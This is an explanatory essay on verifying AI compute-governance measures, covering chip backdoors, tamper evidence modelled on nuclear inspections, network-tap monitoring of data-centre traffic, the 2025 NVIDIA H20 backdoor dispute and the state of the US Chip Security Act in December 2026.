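States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wires and edit its circuits. Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to do this to thousands of chips one by one, and sees a greater danger in a backdoor added during design, packaging or manufacture, because every copy would contain it. Comparing chips with a reference record later would not reveal such a backdoor, since the record would come from a compromised unit. Inspectors therefore have to examine the design and dismantle samples before certification.

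The argument about scale is sound for meters and off-switches, because a cheater would have to disable them on many accelerators. It is less reassuring when a single success is enough. For example, a state that stole the manufacturer's signing key could forge reports for any number of chips without opening them.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Ansari concludes that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. It should make cheating more expensive than compliance for the two weaker tiers, and for states it should ensure that an attack leaves evidence. The model is the IAEA, whose inspectors cannot physically stop a government from diverting nuclear material but have a good chance of detecting it.

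Advanced chips and nuclear material are both countable and expensive, and both come from a small number of facilities. A register of chips would work much like the accounts that nuclear sites keep of their material. Baker argued in 2023 that, with some preparation, the problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already managed.

The comparison with nuclear material is weaker for altered components than for missing accelerators. Nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors at a border can find it, whereas a smuggled GPU gives off nothing distinctive. More importantly, an inspector who weighs and analyses nuclear material is measuring what the treaty restricts. An accelerator with a disconnected meter has the same weight, serial number and speed as before, so the inspector has to find a change in one wire.

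Inspections may also detect tampering too late. Suppose inspectors visit every six months, and the owner disables the meters the day after a visit, trains a forbidden model for three months and is caught at the next inspection. The seals and measurements have worked, but the owner can already copy the model to any other computer, so taking the accelerators away would not undo the violation. Tamper evidence is therefore better suited to limits that a state must break for years to gain much, or to cases where the penalty for being caught is severe. The IAEA does not set such penalties, and neither would an AI inspectorate that depended on its members' consent.

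Nuclear verification also took decades to build, and an AI agreement might have only a few years.

### Monitoring the traffic instead

Cankaya would never trust a chip made by a rival state and therefore proposes a system that does not rely on the accelerator. The system has to work with existing accelerators because new ones take years to reach data centres.

A total count of operations would not be enough for Cankaya's purposes. The hardest violation to catch is the secret use of an approved model for a banned purpose, such as fraud, and a meter would record the same number of operations for a permitted use. The verifier therefore needs evidence of each piece of work the model did.

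The proposed system collects that evidence with network taps, simple devices that copy the traffic on the data centre's cables. The process has four steps:

1. The taps calculate a hash of the traffic and send only the signed hash to the verifier. The prover keeps the traffic itself.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce the matching records.
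3. The prover enters the records into an isolated computer system, which checks them against the hashes and runs the same work again to see whether it gives the same result.
4. The system releases only an answer in a format that both sides agreed in advance.

The two sides don't need a digital chip that they both trust, because each can repeat the calculations on processors it made itself and compare the results. The prover also receives a copy of everything the taps send out, so it can check that they are not leaking secrets. Oxford researchers take a similar approach in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which covers all the data entering and leaving a cluster.

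This removes some of the most difficult physical checks but makes others more important.

| What an inspector might check | If the accelerator enforces the rule | If the verifier monitors traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring inside the GPU die | essential for a meter or off-switch | unnecessary |
| GPU's secret key and firmware | essential | useful, but not relied on |
| Hidden radios, cables and storage | matter if data can bypass a guarantee processor | essential |
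| Undeclared accelerators | essential | essential |
| The taps and their cabling | not applicable | essential |

The verifier judges a GPU by its inputs and outputs, so a cut wire inside it no longer matters. Hidden hard drives and extra cables are a serious concern because they could carry data past the taps. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre and of suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the seals and the analogue parts that control the movement of data. The design includes memory wipes and accounting for computing resources, which leave less room for work that never crosses a tap.

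The taps need protection from tampering too, but they should be much easier to verify than GPUs. Cankaya describes them as FPGA devices with no software, so the published experiments on FPGAs and small boards are more likely to apply to a tap than to a 2,300-watt accelerator.

Cankaya invites corrections to the paper, which is a working draft, and acknowledges that its section on threats is underdeveloped. A location check is still the better tool for export control, because the system needs the owner's cooperation and so could not find a smuggled GPU in a data centre that no inspector knows about.

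### Objections to the checks

Surveillance is one of the main objections. Ansari warns that an oppressive government could misuse a register of chips, and that records of computing work reveal what customers are doing. A location check collects the least, since it needs only an identity and a reply time. Traffic monitoring captures far more, including business secrets. Its privacy depends on the prover keeping the records and on the isolated computer releasing only the agreed answer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns, about an earlier Senate bill, that attackers who found a flaw in a compulsory tracking feature might be able to locate chips in sensitive government and military systems, or even disable them.

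Trade secrets are a bigger problem for component checks than for location checks, because component checks may need detailed images and power traces. Cankaya's approach has the advantage that the verifier does not need the GPU's design.

The risk of disabling accelerators by accident is mainly an objection to off-switches. An owner could lose the use of a data centre because the licensing authority's server failed or a government refused to sign a licence. A larger usage allowance would keep the accelerators running through a long outage, but smuggled ones would run for just as long. Another proposal would reduce an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its performance, which is hardly better for the owner. A system that only reports violations avoids this problem but leaves enforcement to somebody else.

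Costs are hard to compare because the estimates cover different things. Cankaya wants traffic monitoring to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, those limits are $300 million and $30 million. Ansari estimates how much space enforcement circuits would occupy on a chip, but not how much adding them would cost.

### China's questions about the H20

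The dispute over NVIDIA's H20, a less powerful GPU made for the Chinese market, shows that a buyer may distrust both the manufacturer and its government. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the chip and, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), to provide documents as proof. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* shows that the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. The regulator also said that unnamed American experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies as already mature. Its published statement gave no technical evidence of a backdoor.

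NVIDIA denied the allegation the same day, according to Yicai Global's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. Its longer answer in August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, states that its GPUs do not and should not have such features. NVIDIA mainly argues that hackers could exploit any built-in off-switch. It cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the existence of government access damaged users' trust. NVIDIA accepts monitoring software that customers knowingly choose to use.

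But less than two weeks after the summons, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had been discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. China also had commercial reasons to favour its own chips, so its motives are hard to separate.

Comparing H20s with a reference record could not have settled whether they had a backdoor, because a backdoor in the design would be in the record too. China would have needed to do its own teardowns and see NVIDIA's design files, which NVIDIA has obvious reasons not to share. A treaty would face the same problem if one side certified the hardware for both. Joint certification would help, but trusting only chips from one's own side, as Cankaya suggests, is simpler.

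### The law in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, the most relevant US bill, is close to becoming law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December, the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress, which has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, still has to pass this one, and the president has to sign it.

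The Act deals with where accelerators are, not what they contain. Huizenga's June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on data-centre AI chips sent abroad. Exporters could meet this requirement with periodic audits at the customer's site, signed statements from a reliable company that every chip is accounted for, or location checks using landmark servers. Eastland's sources say the bills changed little in the final negotiations.

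Two provisions come close to requiring component verification. A company that vouches for its chips would have to keep secure control of them, including supervising any repairs. The Commerce Department could also require reports of tampering, but only tampering with the security mechanism. An exporter would not have to compare the chip, its board or its power supply with a record made at the factory. The June text also excludes central processors and network switch chips, and does not apply to accelerators inside the United States.

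The text orders a study, within two years, of ways to prevent tampering and the cost of defeating them on a large scale. The department could then require stronger mechanisms, which might eventually include component verification. The text does not direct the department to require off-switches, or location checks that need new hardware.

In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the government would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million by 2031. That figure leaves out what exporters would spend on the mechanisms. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But the bill's co-sponsor Bill Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep.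 Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

Existing rules do not require component checks. American export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips, but Ansari notes that they provide no way to verify what happens after the sale. A Commerce Department rule from November 2026 covers Chinese companies' remote access to clusters of chips. In Europe, the AI Act's threshold still depends on figures that developers report.

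NVIDIA has gone further than the law requires on location tracking. On 30 November it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The software uses server data and communication delays to estimate where the GPUs are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA's 2025 statement had envisaged letting customers choose whether to use the software, but these companies no longer have that choice. The tracking is still done by software and is not a hardware switch.

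TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA also plans to inspect shipments after they arrive. These inspections are meant to confirm that the equipment is still at an authorised site, which an inspector can usually do without removing a cooling plate.
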